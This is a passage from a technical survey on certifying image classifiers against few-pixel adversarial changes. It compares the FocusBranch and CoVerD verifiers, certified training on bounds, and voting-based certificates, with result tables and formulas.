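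The recorded success rate is then 100 per cent for a range of sizes, so the recursion cannot use it to find the best one. For example, a failed block of 50 pixels at t = 5 can be covered by six blocks of 42. To construct them, 48 of the pixels are divided into six groups of eight, and each block leaves out a different group. Any five pixels touch at most five groups, so some block contains all five. Smaller groups give coverings with six blocks of 43 to 49 pixels, and any covering by blocks of fewer than 50 pixels needs at least six. If all these sizes have a recorded success rate of 100 per cent, the recursion predicts six queries for each, and tiny differences in the measured times decide the plan.

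The choice of block size matters if the block contains five pixels that really are hard to prove safe. On average, 2.4 of the six smaller blocks contain all five pixels if each block has 42 pixels, and 5.4 do if each has 49. In the extreme case, a plan that goes from 50 pixels to 42 one pixel at a time ends up with about 674,000 failing blocks of 42, counting repeats, instead of 2.4.

### Repeated runs

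Timing noise may explain why the same verifier can prove different numbers of images from one run to the next. When Deng and colleagues reran their non-parallel test on the 1,000-neuron network at t = 5 with identical settings, FocusBranch proved 18 images instead of 15, and CoVerD with the top-t bounds of Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen proved 12 instead of 18. The rerun reversed their order, so a lead of a few images on one network is weak evidence that one verifier is better. The two runs almost always used the same starting level and first covering, and calculated bounds at about the same speed. Deng and colleagues conclude that the difference most likely came from the later refinement sizes, which both programs select using measured times.

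Many of the affected images are close to the time limit. In the experiment without parallel processing, CoVerD proved 32 cases across all networks that FocusBranch did not. With parallel processing, FocusBranch proved each of them within two minutes. FocusBranch's planning was also less reliable in the experiment without parallel processing, because it used a quarter of the usual samples for larger sets and far fewer for concrete nodes.

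### Probing and fitted curves

FocusBranch searches for rare difficult sets before it starts sampling. It calculates a bound for the whole few-pixel ball, then moves up level by level, splitting only the unproved concrete nodes with the worst bounds. It keeps up to 50 of these per level on fully connected networks and up to 5 on convolutional ones. If any remain at level 3 or above, it limits the mean block size of the first covering at that level to 15 pixels, which leaves fewer refinement steps.

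This precaution is feasible at level 3, where a geometry with 151,740 blocks meets the limit for an MNIST image. The corresponding geometry at level 5 has 426 million blocks, so comparing the computation required will usually favour a lower level if one is practical. The probe can still miss a difficult set, because the nodes with the worst bounds at one level do not necessarily lead to the worst nodes at the next.

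A later version of FocusBranch also replaces the raw success rates for larger sets with a fitted curve at each level:

$$p_k = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + b \log k)}}, \qquad b \le 0.$$

The condition on b ensures that larger sets never appear easier than smaller ones. With the curve, failures among large sets also help estimate the failure rate of small ones. For example, if 99 per cent of 40-pixel sets pass and b = −6, the curve gives a success rate of 61 per cent for 80 pixels and 99.98 per cent for 20. A sample of 800 sets of 20 pixels would probably contain no failures, but the plan now allows for some at that size. If every sample at a level passes, however, there are no failures to inform the curve.

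Deng and colleagues fit the query times with a straight line in k that cannot slope downwards. They use the Theil–Sen method, which takes the median of the slopes between pairs of measurements, so a few unusually slow queries have little effect. They exclude the first size tested, because the GPU is still warming up, and any size with fewer samples than the usual quota.

With both fits, FocusBranch chose the same plan every time in repeated tests. All the reported results come from the earlier version without the fits, so rerunning that version could change the outcome for images near the time limit.

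## How many pixels can be certified, on which networks and at what cost

On small grey-scale images and networks of up to about 4,500 neurons, attacks and proofs together now settle every test image at t = 3 and nearly every one at t = 4. At t = 6, a quarter of the images remain undecided. Colour images and larger networks are much harder, and Deng and colleagues tested them only at t = 3, as in the evaluations of the earlier verifiers.

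### From Calzone to top-t bounds

Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen tested Calzone in 2023 with t up to 5. It usually finished within a few minutes, but the hardest cases, such as those at t = 5, took a few hours.

CoVerD followed in 2024 and ran on eight A100 GPUs with a limit of five hours per image. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* reports that CoVerD was on average 2.8 times faster than Calzone at t = 4 and 5.1 times faster at t = 5, where Calzone often timed out. It also produced the first proofs at t = 6, within 42 minutes, and completed 73 per cent of a new set of harder cases.

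The gain is larger at t = 5, probably because Calzone's coverings are less efficient there. Relative to the Schönheim bound, they have on average 4.4 times as many blocks as CoVerD's at t = 4 and 9.9 times as many at t = 5. The speed-ups are smaller than these ratios because both verifiers also spend time on refinement, which CoVerD left largely unchanged.

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen then measured how much top-t bounds speed up CoVerD. For each network, they took the largest t from CoVerD's earlier tests and ran CoVerD with and without the bounds three times per image, using different random seeds, again on eight A100s with a five-hour limit. On the robust images, the bounds made CoVerD between 1.24 and 7.07 times faster, depending on the network, with a geometric mean of 3.16. The version with the bounds was slower on some images, but only where both versions finished within minutes.

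These speed-ups compare total running times, so they depend mostly on the slowest images. They may understate the gain because they exclude images on which the original CoVerD timed out in all three runs, even if the new version finished. The two figures come from different sets of images, so multiplying 5.1 by 3.16 would not reliably give the combined speed-up.

All these times depend on the hardware. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen report that the running time is roughly inversely proportional to the number of GPUs, so a proof that takes an hour on eight GPUs would take about eight hours on one.

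### FocusBranch on 13 networks

Deng and colleagues tested FocusBranch on eight networks from the CoVerD experiments and on five fully connected networks trained against few-pixel attacks. Such training makes proofs easier. They used four H100 GPUs and allowed 30 minutes per image, or an hour on the largest network. They tested most networks on 100 images, but the large MNIST network and the CIFAR-10 network on only ten each.

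The table gives the number of images FocusBranch proved robust, followed by the number of candidates. "Trained on attacks" means trained on attacks that change every pixel slightly.

| Network | Neurons | Correctly classified | t = 3 | t = 4 | t = 5 | t = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, few-pixel training | 384 | 99 of 100 | 89/89 | 85/85 | 70/73 | 49/61 |
| MNIST, fully connected, few-pixel training | 512 | 100 of 100 | 90/90 | 70/72 | 52/57 | 29/46 |
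| MNIST, fully connected, few-pixel training | 1,000 | 100 of 100 | 89/89 | 80/80 | 61/70 | 29/60 |
| MNIST, fully connected, few-pixel training | 1,024 | 100 of 100 | 94/94 | 87/88 | 70/79 | 38/68 |
| MNIST, fully connected, few-pixel training | 1,536 | 100 of 100 | 92/92 | 84/84 | 67/74 | 42/66 |
| MNIST, fully connected, trained on attacks | 1,000 | 99 of 100 | 91/91 | 81/82 | 47/68 | 13/59 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 3,604 | 98 of 100 | 87/87 | 81/81 | 69/73 | 49/64 |
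| MNIST, small convolutional, trained on attacks | 3,604 | 94 of 100 | 84/84 | 74/74 | 67/67 | 55/62 |
| MNIST, medium convolutional, trained on attacks | 4,504 | 99 of 100 | 90/90 | 85/85 | 72/76 | 41/68 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 34,688 | 9 of 10 | 8/9 | – | – | – |
| Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional, trained on attacks | 3,604 | 83 of 100 | 66/66 | 58/58 | 34/49 | 18/45 |
| Fashion-MNIST, medium convolutional, trained on attacks | 4,504 | 86 of 100 | 68/68 | 54/60 | 32/54 | 4/47 |
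| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, trained on attacks | 4,852 | 9 of 10 | 4/5 | – | – | – |

Across all networks, FocusBranch proved 952 of 954 candidates at t = 3 (99.8 per cent), 839 of 849 at t = 4 (98.8 per cent), 641 of 740 at t = 5 (86.6 per cent) and 367 of 646 at t = 6 (56.8 per cent). A proof took 68 seconds on average. The other 390 candidates count as timeouts.

### Proofs per candidate and proofs per image

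The share of candidates proved measures how well the verifier did on the images that might be robust. Certified accuracy is the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust, so it also depends on how good the network is. The two measures can rank networks differently. At t = 5, FocusBranch proved 91.2 per cent of the candidates on the 512-neuron network and 88.6 per cent on the 1,024-neuron one, but certified accuracy was 52 per cent for the first and 70 per cent for the second, because 43 of the first network's 100 images have a known attack within five pixels.

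A row of the table can also show how robust the individual images are. On the small MNIST convolutional network trained on attacks, FocusBranch proved every candidate up to t = 5. The 94 correctly classified images therefore divide up as follows:

- Ten have an attack that changes at most three pixels.
- Ten withstand every change of three pixels but not of four.
- Seven withstand four but not five.
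- Five withstand five but not six.
- Fifty-five withstand six.
- Seven withstand five, and it is unknown whether they withstand six.

Adding up the 11 networks with 100 images each gives 1,100 cases for each value of t:

| t | Misclassified or attack known | Proved robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 160 | 940 | 0 |
| 4 | 251 | 839 | 10 |
| 5 | 360 | 641 | 99 |
| 6 | 454 | 367 | 279 |

At t = 3, the average certified accuracy of these networks is 85.5 per cent. Every other image is misclassified or has a known attack, so raising this figure would require a better network rather than a better verifier. At t = 6, the average is 33 per cent, and a perfect verifier could raise it to at most 59 per cent, depending on how many of the 279 undecided images are robust.

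The small number of test images limits how far these results generalise. If the 100 images were a random sample, a certified accuracy of 52 per cent would be consistent with about 42 to 62 per cent on similar images. For the CIFAR-10 network, the proof rate of 80 per cent reflects four certified images out of ten, which is consistent with a certified accuracy of 12 to 74 per cent.

### Comparison with CoVerD

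Deng and colleagues also ran CoVerD with top-t bounds under their own time limits:

| t | Candidates | CoVerD with top-t bounds | FocusBranch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 954 | 950 | 952 |
| 4 | 849 | 782 | 839 |
| 5 | 740 | 375 | 641 |
| 6 | 646 | 131 | 367 |

At t = 3, the two verifiers differ mainly in speed. On the 512-neuron network, the average proof took 0.3 seconds with FocusBranch and 26.6 seconds with CoVerD using top-t bounds.

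At t = 5, FocusBranch's lead varies widely between networks. It leads by only three images on the small MNIST convolutional network trained on attacks (67 against 64), but by 38 on the fully connected network with the same kind of training (47 against 9).

At t = 5, adding top-t bounds to CoVerD raised the number of candidates it proved from 99 to 196 on convolutional networks and from 1 to 179 on fully connected ones. The smaller gain on convolutional networks fits the earlier observation that limiting the attacker to t pixels tightens the bounds less when a neuron depends on only a few pixels.

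The time limit also affects these counts. Thirty minutes on four GPUs is two GPU-hours per image, whereas CoVerD's original evaluation allowed 40 GPU-hours. The H100 is faster than the A100, but CoVerD would probably still prove many more images robust under its original limit.

The CIFAR-10 comparison is less direct. Deng and colleagues could not run CoVerD with top-t bounds on their machine using the 50 solver processes from its original tests, so they used the running times that Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen had measured on eight A100s. They counted every proof that took longer than 30 minutes as a timeout, which left CoVerD with three proofs, compared with four for FocusBranch.

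The average times need the same caution as in the MILP comparison. On the largest network, FocusBranch averaged 793 seconds and CoVerD with top-t bounds averaged 1,091. But FocusBranch's average includes an image that took it 52 minutes and that CoVerD failed to prove within the hour. On the seven images that both proved, FocusBranch averaged 457 seconds.

### How much comes from batching

A GPU is most efficient when it performs the same calculation on many inputs at once. FocusBranch therefore calculates bounds for large pixel sets in batches of up to 800 on fully connected networks and up to 400 on most convolutional ones. CoVerD can divide its sets among several GPUs but cannot process them in batches.

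The rerun on a single GPU without parallel processing shows how much of the lead comes from the algorithm. Deng and colleagues used t = 5 and t = 6 for most networks and t = 3 for the large MNIST network and the CIFAR-10 network. The table omits CIFAR-10, where neither verifier proved any image robust in this test.

| Verifier and hardware use | Fully connected | Convolutional | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
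| FocusBranch, no parallelism | 292 | 140 | 432 |
| CoVerD with top-t bounds, no parallelism | 197 | 155 | 352 |
| FocusBranch, four GPUs and batching | 567 | 449 | 1,016 |
| CoVerD with top-t bounds, four GPUs | 249 | 264 | 513 |

Without parallelism, FocusBranch's lead shrinks from 503 proofs to 80. On the images that both verifiers proved, it was still 2.9 times faster.

Without parallelism, FocusBranch verified fewer images than CoVerD on convolutional networks and was only 1.1 times faster where both succeeded. With parallelism, it was 11.5 times faster on the same networks and values of t, so its speed advantage there comes mainly from batching. This makes sense because FocusBranch nearly always starts at level t on these networks, as CoVerD always does. Deng and colleagues describe batching as routine and do not claim it as a contribution. Adding it to CoVerD might close much of the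 speed gap.

On fully connected networks, FocusBranch's algorithm helps even without parallelism, but it produces many more proofs on only some of the networks. On the four networks with 384, 512, 1,024 and 1,536 neurons, FocusBranch proved 268 cases without parallelism and CoVerD with top-t bounds proved 174. Even with four GPUs, CoVerD proved only 201. On the two 1,000-neuron networks, the totals without parallelism were almost equal, at 24 and 23. FocusBranch was still 2.5 to 5.3 times faster on the images that both proved, but there were few of these.

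The largest network is an exception among the convolutional ones. Without parallelism, FocusBranch proved seven of the nine candidates and CoVerD with top-t bounds proved two. Batching helps less on this network, because FocusBranch processes only five sets at a time. With four GPUs, FocusBranch was 2.2 to 2.7 times faster on each image that both verifiers proved.

### What makes a proof expensive

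The following table shows FocusBranch's average time per proof in seconds, with parallelism:

| Network | t = 3 | t = 4 | t = 5 | t = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 384 neurons | under 0.1 | 0.5 | 5.4 | 53.5 |
| MNIST, fully connected, 1,536 neurons | 0.5 | 12.9 | 34.9 | 193.1 |
| MNIST, fully connected, 1,000 neurons, trained on attacks | 4.7 | 82.3 | 192.4 | 401.1 |
| MNIST, small convolutional, trained on attacks | 8.7 | 19.6 | 49.4 | 131.0 |
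| Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional, trained on attacks | 10.0 | 57.8 | 169.3 | 329.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, medium convolutional, trained on attacks | 16.6 | 134.7 | 304.8 | 602.3 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, trained on attacks | 302.0 | – | – | – |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 793.3 | – | – | – |

Verification takes longer on every network as t grows, but the time grows much more slowly than the number of pixel subsets. From t = 3 to t = 5, the number of subsets in an MNIST image grows 30,000-fold, but the average time on the small MNIST convolutional network trained on attacks rose less than sixfold. This is partly because images with attacks of four or five pixels are excluded from the average at t = 5, and these probably include many of the harder ones. FocusBranch proved all the remaining candidates robust, so timeouts do not distort the comparison.

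Timeouts distort most of the other averages at t = 5 and t = 6. FocusBranch stops after 30 minutes, so an image that would need three hours does not raise the average. On the medium Fashion-MNIST network at t = 6, the average of 602 seconds covers four proofs, while 43 candidates timed out.

The two small convolutional networks trained on attacks show how much loose bounds matter. Both have 3,604 neurons and take 784-pixel images. At t = 5, FocusBranch proved all 67 candidates on the MNIST network but only 34 of 49 on the Fashion-MNIST network, where a proof took more than three times as long. The whole-ball test by Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen had already suggested looser bounds on the Fashion-MNIST network at t = 1.

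The number of neurons predicts proof time poorly when the networks differ in other ways. At t = 5, a proof took 35 seconds on the fully connected network with 1,536 neurons, but 192 seconds on the one with 1,000 neurons that had no few-pixel training.

Depth has a less consistent effect. At t = 6, the fully connected networks with two, four and six layers of 256 neurons took an average of 54, 91 and 193 seconds, which is consistent with each layer loosening the bounds. At t = 5, however, the four-layer network took longer than the six-layer one. The share of candidates proved at t = 6 was also almost the same for the two-layer and six-layer networks, at 63 and 64 per cent. The networks also have different weights, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of depth.

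The large MNIST network is deeper and much bigger than the others. It has about ten times as many neurons as the small convolutional network without attack training, and its proofs at t = 3 took about 100 times as long. Deng and colleagues attribute the difficulty to looser bounds, which make FocusBranch rely heavily on the exact solver. Proof times also varied widely between images, with seven of the eight proofs on this network taking between 5 and 11 minutes and the eighth taking 52.

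Colour images take more computation to verify because each changed pixel can alter three values, and CIFAR-10 images also have more pixels. At t = 3, a proof took 302 seconds on the CIFAR-10 network and 17 seconds on the medium Fashion-MNIST network, which has nearly as many neurons. The CIFAR-10 run also used ten times as many solver processes.

### The cost of a whole test set

Deng and colleagues tested at most 100 images per network. On the small MNIST convolutional network without attack training, at t = 5, 69 proofs took 134 seconds each and four timeouts took up to 30 minutes each. That is roughly four and a half hours per 100 images, which suggests up to 19 days for the full MNIST test set of 10,000 images on four H100s. Nearly half of this time would go to images on which FocusBranch times out.

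For the fully connected network with 1,000 neurons and no few-pixel training, the same calculation gives up to 54 days, about four fifths of it spent on timeouts. Better attacks could reduce this time if some of the undecided images are vulnerable. A shorter time limit would also reduce it, but fewer proofs would finish.

### Larger networks and images

The largest network on which Deng and colleagues or Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen report few-pixel proofs has 34,688 neurons. The VGGNet-16 network in the annual verification contest is much larger, but its single-pixel task involves no search over subsets of pixels. To reach larger networks, Deng and colleagues suggest combining their splitting method with tighter bounds and reducing the repeated work that overlapping pixel sets cause.

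Larger images would be a problem even if the bounds were much tighter. VGGNet-16 usually takes colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 pixels. Such an image has 1.3 billion pairs of pixels and 21 trillion sets of three, almost nine times the number of sets of five in an MNIST image. At t = 1, there are only 50,176 pixels to check, so the main obstacle is proving each one safe on a network as large as VGGNet-16.

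## Changing the classifier to make the guarantee cheaper

When verification takes too long, one can change the classifier instead of the verifier. One option is to train an ordinary network so that bound propagation works better on it. Another is to have many small models vote on the class, so that the vote count provides a certificate without a search over pixel sets.

### Training on the bound

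Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights until it classifies the training images correctly. Training for provability aims to make the lower bound on every margin positive over the whole few-pixel ball. Let $\underline{m}_j$ be the lower bound on the margin of the correct class $c$ over class $j$. The training then minimises

$$\log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq c} e^{-\underline{m}_j}\Big).$$

This is the usual cross-entropy loss with lower bounds in place of the margins. With two rival classes and bounds of 2 and −1, the loss is 1.35. Raising the second bound to 1 reduces it to 0.41. If any bound is zero or negative, the expression in the brackets is at least 2, so a loss below log 2 (about 0.69) means that every bound is positive and the image is provably robust.

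Chiang and colleagues calculate and reduce this loss as follows:

1. Choose t and take a batch of training images.
2. Bound each first-layer neuron using the t largest absolute weights.
3. Pass the resulting intervals through the remaining layers.
4. Subtract the final weights of the two classes and bound the margin directly. Bounding the two scores separately would be looser, because both depend on the same neurons.
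5. Calculate the loss and its gradient, and adjust the weights.

Training on interval bounds is unstable if the full range of change is permitted from the start. The permitted change therefore starts at zero and increases gradually, reaching the full range after 61 of 100 passes through the MNIST training set.

The loss penalises neurons that depend heavily on a few pixels, the same concentration of weight that loosens the top-t bound on convolutional networks.

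After training, one interval calculation per image replaces the search over pixel sets. Chiang and colleagues trained a separate network for each t, with a single hidden layer of 255 neurons:

| t | MNIST accuracy | MNIST certified | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.4% | 96.0% | 48.4% | 40.0% |
| 4 | 97.8% | 90.8% | 42.2% | 31.2% |
| 10 | 95.2% | 86.8% | 37.0% | 25.6% |

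In the FocusBranch evaluation on MNIST, no network exceeded 72 per cent certified accuracy at t = 5, and many of the remaining images had known attacks. Training for t = 10 produced a network that is robust on far more images, and a much simpler verifier can prove this robustness.

Training for the guarantee greatly reduces accuracy on CIFAR-10. The network trained at t = 10 reached 37.0 per cent, while undefended networks averaged about 66 per cent across three small architectures. The guarantee is also weaker than it looks, because the formula selects single colour values rather than whole pixels. A proof for ten values covers every change to three pixels, but not every change to four.

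*Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* uses tighter bounds in the same loss, with intervals for the hidden layers and linear bounds for the output. Bounding every margin separately takes a lot of computation when there are many classes, so the paper bounds the loss directly, treating it as the network's only output. With this shortcut, training on CIFAR-10 took 2.8 to 4.1 times as long as ordinary training, compared with about twice as long for intervals alone. These times are for attackers who may change every pixel slightly.

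The paper's closest counterpart to few-pixel training is an experiment on text, where the attacker may replace up to six words of a sentence with synonyms. An ordinarily trained Transformer classified 82.0 per cent of the test sentences correctly, but only 38.7 per cent were also provably safe. Training on the bounds lowered accuracy to 78.5 per cent and raised the certified share to 77.4 per cent. Synonyms give an attacker much less freedom than arbitrary pixel values, so this training may lower accuracy more for images.

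Training a network on attacks does not reliably make it easier to verify. According to the auto_LiRPA documentation, plain intervals usually give very loose bounds on the attack-trained network in its demonstration.

### The same network before and after

The closest test of what few-pixel training does for an exact verifier comes from Deng and colleagues. They took a fully connected MNIST network with 1,000 neurons, called bfc1, and retrained it against few-pixel attacks to obtain afc5, which has the same size. FocusBranch's results on the two networks compare as follows:

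| t | Attack known, bfc1 | Attack known, afc5 | Proved, bfc1 | Proved, afc5 | Undecided, bfc1 | Undecided, afc5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 11 | 91 | 89 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 17 | 20 | 81 | 80 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 31 | 30 | 47 | 61 | 21 | 9 |
| 6 | 40 | 40 | 13 | 29 | 46 | 31 |

The number of images with a known attack hardly changed after retraining, rising slightly at t = 3 and t = 4, but more images could be proved robust. FocusBranch proved 14 more at t = 5 and 16 more at t = 6. Where it could prove nearly all candidates on both networks, it was faster on afc5, taking 0.9 seconds instead of 4.7 at t = 3 and 30 seconds instead of 82 at t = 4. CoVerD with top-t bounds also proved more images robust, 31 instead of 9 at t = 5, so the improvement does not depend on how FocusBranch splits.

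The comparison does not isolate the effect of the few-pixel loss, because the retrained network also had more training overall and there is no control network with the same amount of additional ordinary training. It also covers only one pair of networks, and bfc1 had already been trained on attacks that change every pixel slightly. Still, the gain at t = 5 is larger than the differences of three and six proofs that Deng and colleagues saw when they repeated runs without parallel processing.

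Deng and colleagues followed the training configuration of *auto_LiRPA*, whose L0 routine assumes inputs between 0 and 1. If they used this routine on standardised inputs, the training bound covered too narrow a range of pixel values, which may have made training less effective. The proofs would still be valid, because FocusBranch calculates its own bounds.

Retraining did not visibly reduce accuracy, as afc5 classified all 100 test images correctly and bfc1 classified 99. A sample this small cannot rule out a loss of one or two percentage points.

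### Voting over disjoint sets of pixels

A classifier can also be built so that its structure limits the effect of changing t pixels. In *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023) describe feature partition aggregation, which divides the pixels into T disjoint sets, trains a separate sub-model on each, and predicts the class that gets the most votes from the sub-models.

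Every pixel belongs to exactly one sub-model, so changing t pixels alters at most t votes. An altered vote can take one vote from the winner and give it to a rival, which reduces the winner's lead by at most 2. Let $N_c$ be the number of votes for the winning class $c$ and $N_j$ the number for the runner-up $j$. If ties go to the class with the lower number, the prediction is safe for every t up to

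$$\left\lfloor \frac{N_c - N_j - \mathbf{1}[\,j < c\,]}{2} \right\rfloor.$$

Suppose 60 sub-models vote on a handwritten digit. The digit 3 gets 30 votes, 8 gets 15, and 2, 5 and 9 get five each. The lead is 15, so the certificate holds for seven pixels. If seven votes switched from 3 to 8, 3 would still lead by 23 to 22, but an eighth switch could put 8 ahead.

This argument needs no bounds on neurons and works for any range of pixel values. Rounding does not affect it, as long as each sub-model always returns the same class for the same input. It also covers an attacker who changes the same t pixels in every training image, since those pixels influence only the sub-models that read them. But it assumes that one changed pixel can always change a sub-model's vote, so the true radius may be larger than the certified one.

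In the example, 15 votes went to digits that had no chance of winning. A second round can use them by having each sub-model vote for whichever of the two leading digits it scores higher. If 12 of those 15 sub-models prefer 3 to 8, the result is 42 to 18. The attacker must now alter 13 votes to make 8 win this round, because altering 12 would only produce a tie, which goes to 3.

The certificate also has to rule out two other attacks. The first pushes 3 out of the top two places, which would take 14 altered votes here. The second replaces 8 with another digit in the second round, and that digit then beats 3. This also takes more than 12 changes if 3 leads each of the other digits by at least 26 votes in a direct comparison. The certificate therefore rises from 7 pixels to 12.

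Hammoudeh and Lowd report the median certified t over the whole test set, counting misclassified images as failures, so a median of 12 means the classifier is correct and certified for 12 pixels on at least half of the images. With the second round, the median was 12 on MNIST and 13 on CIFAR-10. Certifying an image required only one vote and took 2.9 milliseconds on MNIST and 7.3 milliseconds on CIFAR-10 with a single consumer graphics card, even though a 32 by 32 pixel CIFAR-10 image has about $2 \times 10^{29}$ subsets of 13 pixels.

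The number of sub-models, T, controls the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The certified t cannot exceed T/2, so a larger T raises this limit but leaves each sub-model with fewer pixels. For the timings above, T was 60 on MNIST, or about 13 pixels per sub-model, and 115 on CIFAR-10, or about nine. With 180 sub-models, 41.6 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images were correctly classified and certified for 24 pixels.

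The choice of pixels for each sub-model also matters. Neighbouring pixels contain much the same information, so Hammoudeh and Lowd spread each set evenly across the image. Compared with random sets, this raised certified accuracy by up to 15.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10. Overlapping sets give each sub-model more information, but one changed pixel can then alter several votes, and finding the best certificate becomes NP-hard in general. Overlapping sets did slightly better than random disjoint ones but often worse than evenly spread ones.

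### Randomised ablation

Levine and Feizi's randomised ablation, the high-probability method from the first section, takes all its votes from one model. The model classifies copies of the image that each show only e randomly selected pixels, so a changed pixel can affect a vote only if it is one of the pixels shown.

For a CIFAR-10 image with e = 15 and t = 10, the chance that a random selection contains at least one changed pixel is

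$$1 - \binom{1014}{15} \Big/ \binom{1024}{15} \approx 0.138.$$

The attacker can therefore alter at most 13.8 per cent of all possible votes, so a class with more than 63.8 per cent of them keeps its majority whatever the attacker does. On MNIST with e = 25, the same calculation gives 27.8 per cent, so the class needs more than 77.8 per cent.

This reasoning would give a deterministic guarantee if one could count every vote. But there are about $10^{33}$ ways to select 15 of 1,024 pixels, so the method estimates each class's share of the votes from up to 100,000 random selections. A statistical test then gives a lower limit on the leading class's true share, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Feature partition aggregation has few enough votes to count them all, so its guarantee is deterministic.

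*Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) derives a stronger certificate for randomised ablation and also covers the weaker property that a label stays among the k highest-ranked classes. In Hammoudeh and Lowd's tests, the improved analysis raised the median certified t from 8 to 10 on MNIST and from 7 to 10 on CIFAR-10.

### What the guarantees cost

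The table brings together the results for t = 10 and above. "At least 50%" follows from the reported medians.

| Classifier | Dataset | t | Accuracy | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on interval bounds | MNIST | 10 | 95.2% | 86.8% |
| Randomised ablation, original | MNIST | 10 | 96.7% | 29.2% |
| Randomised ablation, improved | MNIST | 10 | 93.1% | at least 50% |
| Feature partition aggregation | MNIST | 10 | 96.1% | at least 50% |
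| Feature partition aggregation | MNIST | 12 | 87.2% | at least 50% |
| Trained on interval bounds | CIFAR-10 | 10 colour values | 37.0% | 25.6% |
| Randomised ablation, original | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 78.3% | 45.0% |
| Randomised ablation, improved | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 64.7% | at least 50% |
| Feature partition aggregation | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 75.0% | at least 50% |
| Feature partition aggregation | CIFAR-10 | 13 | 62.4% | at least 50% |

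On MNIST, training on bounds looks like the better choice because it gives high certified accuracy and produces a single small network that needs one evaluation per prediction. On CIFAR-10, voting clearly does better, even though its guarantees cover whole pixels. By comparison, FocusBranch certified four of ten CIFAR-10 images at t = 3.

Voting still loses a good deal of accuracy. Chiang and colleagues report about 89 per cent on CIFAR-10 for a large ordinary network, compared with 62.4 per cent for feature partition aggregation at its highest median. Prediction also takes more computation, because feature partition aggregation evaluates 60 or 115 small models per image. Training the 115 models took about ten times as long as training for randomised ablation, but certifying a CIFAR-10 image with randomised ablation took 5.4 seconds, over 700 times as long as with feature partition aggregation.

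None of these certificates applies to the original network. Retraining produces new weights, which need their own tests and proofs. A voting certificate holds only if the system uses the vote as its prediction. If the system keeps its original network and uses the vote only as a check, changing a single pixel may still fool that network on an image where the vote is certified against changes to 13 pixels.

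With voting, the number of votes need not grow with the number of pixels, which is an advantage for larger images. If a 224 by 224 pixel image were split among 115 sub-models, each would process about 436 pixels, and certification would still take 115 evaluations. The obstacle is training the sub-models. Hammoudeh and Lowd tested only images up to CIFAR-10 size, and they note that earlier certified defences against tampering with training data also avoided the full ImageNet collection because of the computation needed for training.

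## Guarantees for all images of a class

Every proof so far covers one image. A claim about many images can be an average over a test set, a statistical statement about unseen images, or a proof for every input that the network assigns to a class with enough confidence.

### Averaging over a test set

*Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Wu and colleagues, 2018) defines global robustness as the average exact radius over a finite test set. It also states that finding the exact radius of a single image is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it is unlikely to exist. The proof counts the evaluations that a grid search would need in the worst case, which shows that grid search is slow but doesn't rule out a faster method.

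The statement is still true, and a short reduction proves it. Take a logical formula with $v$ yes-or-no variables, in which every clause joins three variables or their negations by "or". Deciding whether some assignment satisfies all the clauses is a standard NP-hard problem. Represent each variable by a pixel $x_i$, and let $s_k$ be the sum of the three terms in clause $k$, with $1 - x_i$ standing for a negation. A small ReLU network can compute the margin

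$$m(x) = \sum_i \big(x_i - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_i - 1)\big) + \sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - s_k) - \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The first sum adds up each pixel's distance to black or white, whichever is nearer. An assignment that satisfies the formula makes both sums zero, so the margin is −½. If no such assignment exists, rounding every pixel to black or white leaves some clause with $s_k = 0$. Before rounding, $s_k$ was at most the first sum, so the two sums together are at least 1 and the margin is at least ½. A uniformly grey image therefore withstands changes to all $v$ pixels exactly when the formula has no solution.

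This argument works only when t = v. For a fixed t, the number of pixel subsets grows only polynomially with image size, so the result does not rule out fast methods for t = 3.

### How the two limits are computed

Ruan and colleagues enclose the radius of each image between a lower and an upper limit, starting at t = 1:

1. For every set of t pixels, evaluate the network on a grid of pixel values and record where the confidence in the predicted class falls most.
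2. Rank the sets by the size of this fall.
3. Apply the top-ranked change. If it alters the classification, the radius is t − 1 and the search ends. Otherwise, raise the lower limit to t.
4. Add the other changes in order of rank until the classification changes, then undo those that the attack does not need. The size of the remaining attack gives the upper limit.
5. Increase t by one and repeat.

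With a grid step of 0.25, each pixel takes four values, so a 784-pixel image needs 4.9 million evaluations at t = 2. The program sends these to the GPU in bulk for many images at once. Ruan and colleagues reached t = 2 on 2,400 full-size MNIST images and t = 3 on 5,300 images shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels. On the shrunken images, the estimated average was 1.97 after the first round and 2.1 at the end. For one difficult image, the first attack changed 27 pixels, but the second round reduced the gap between the limits from 26 to 1. On five large ImageNet networks, they stopped at t = 1 and reported results for a single image.

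The upper limits are reliable because each comes with an attack that anyone can check. To cover pixel values between the grid points, the lower limits assume that the network is Lipschitz continuous, which means that some constant $K$ limits how fast its output can change. ReLU networks always have such a constant, but proving a lower limit requires its value. A pixel can lie up to 0.125 from the nearest grid value, so if $K$ applies to the sum of all pixel changes, three pixels can lower the confidence by up to a further $0.375K$. Ruan and colleagues list the grid step in their experimental settings, but no value for $K$.

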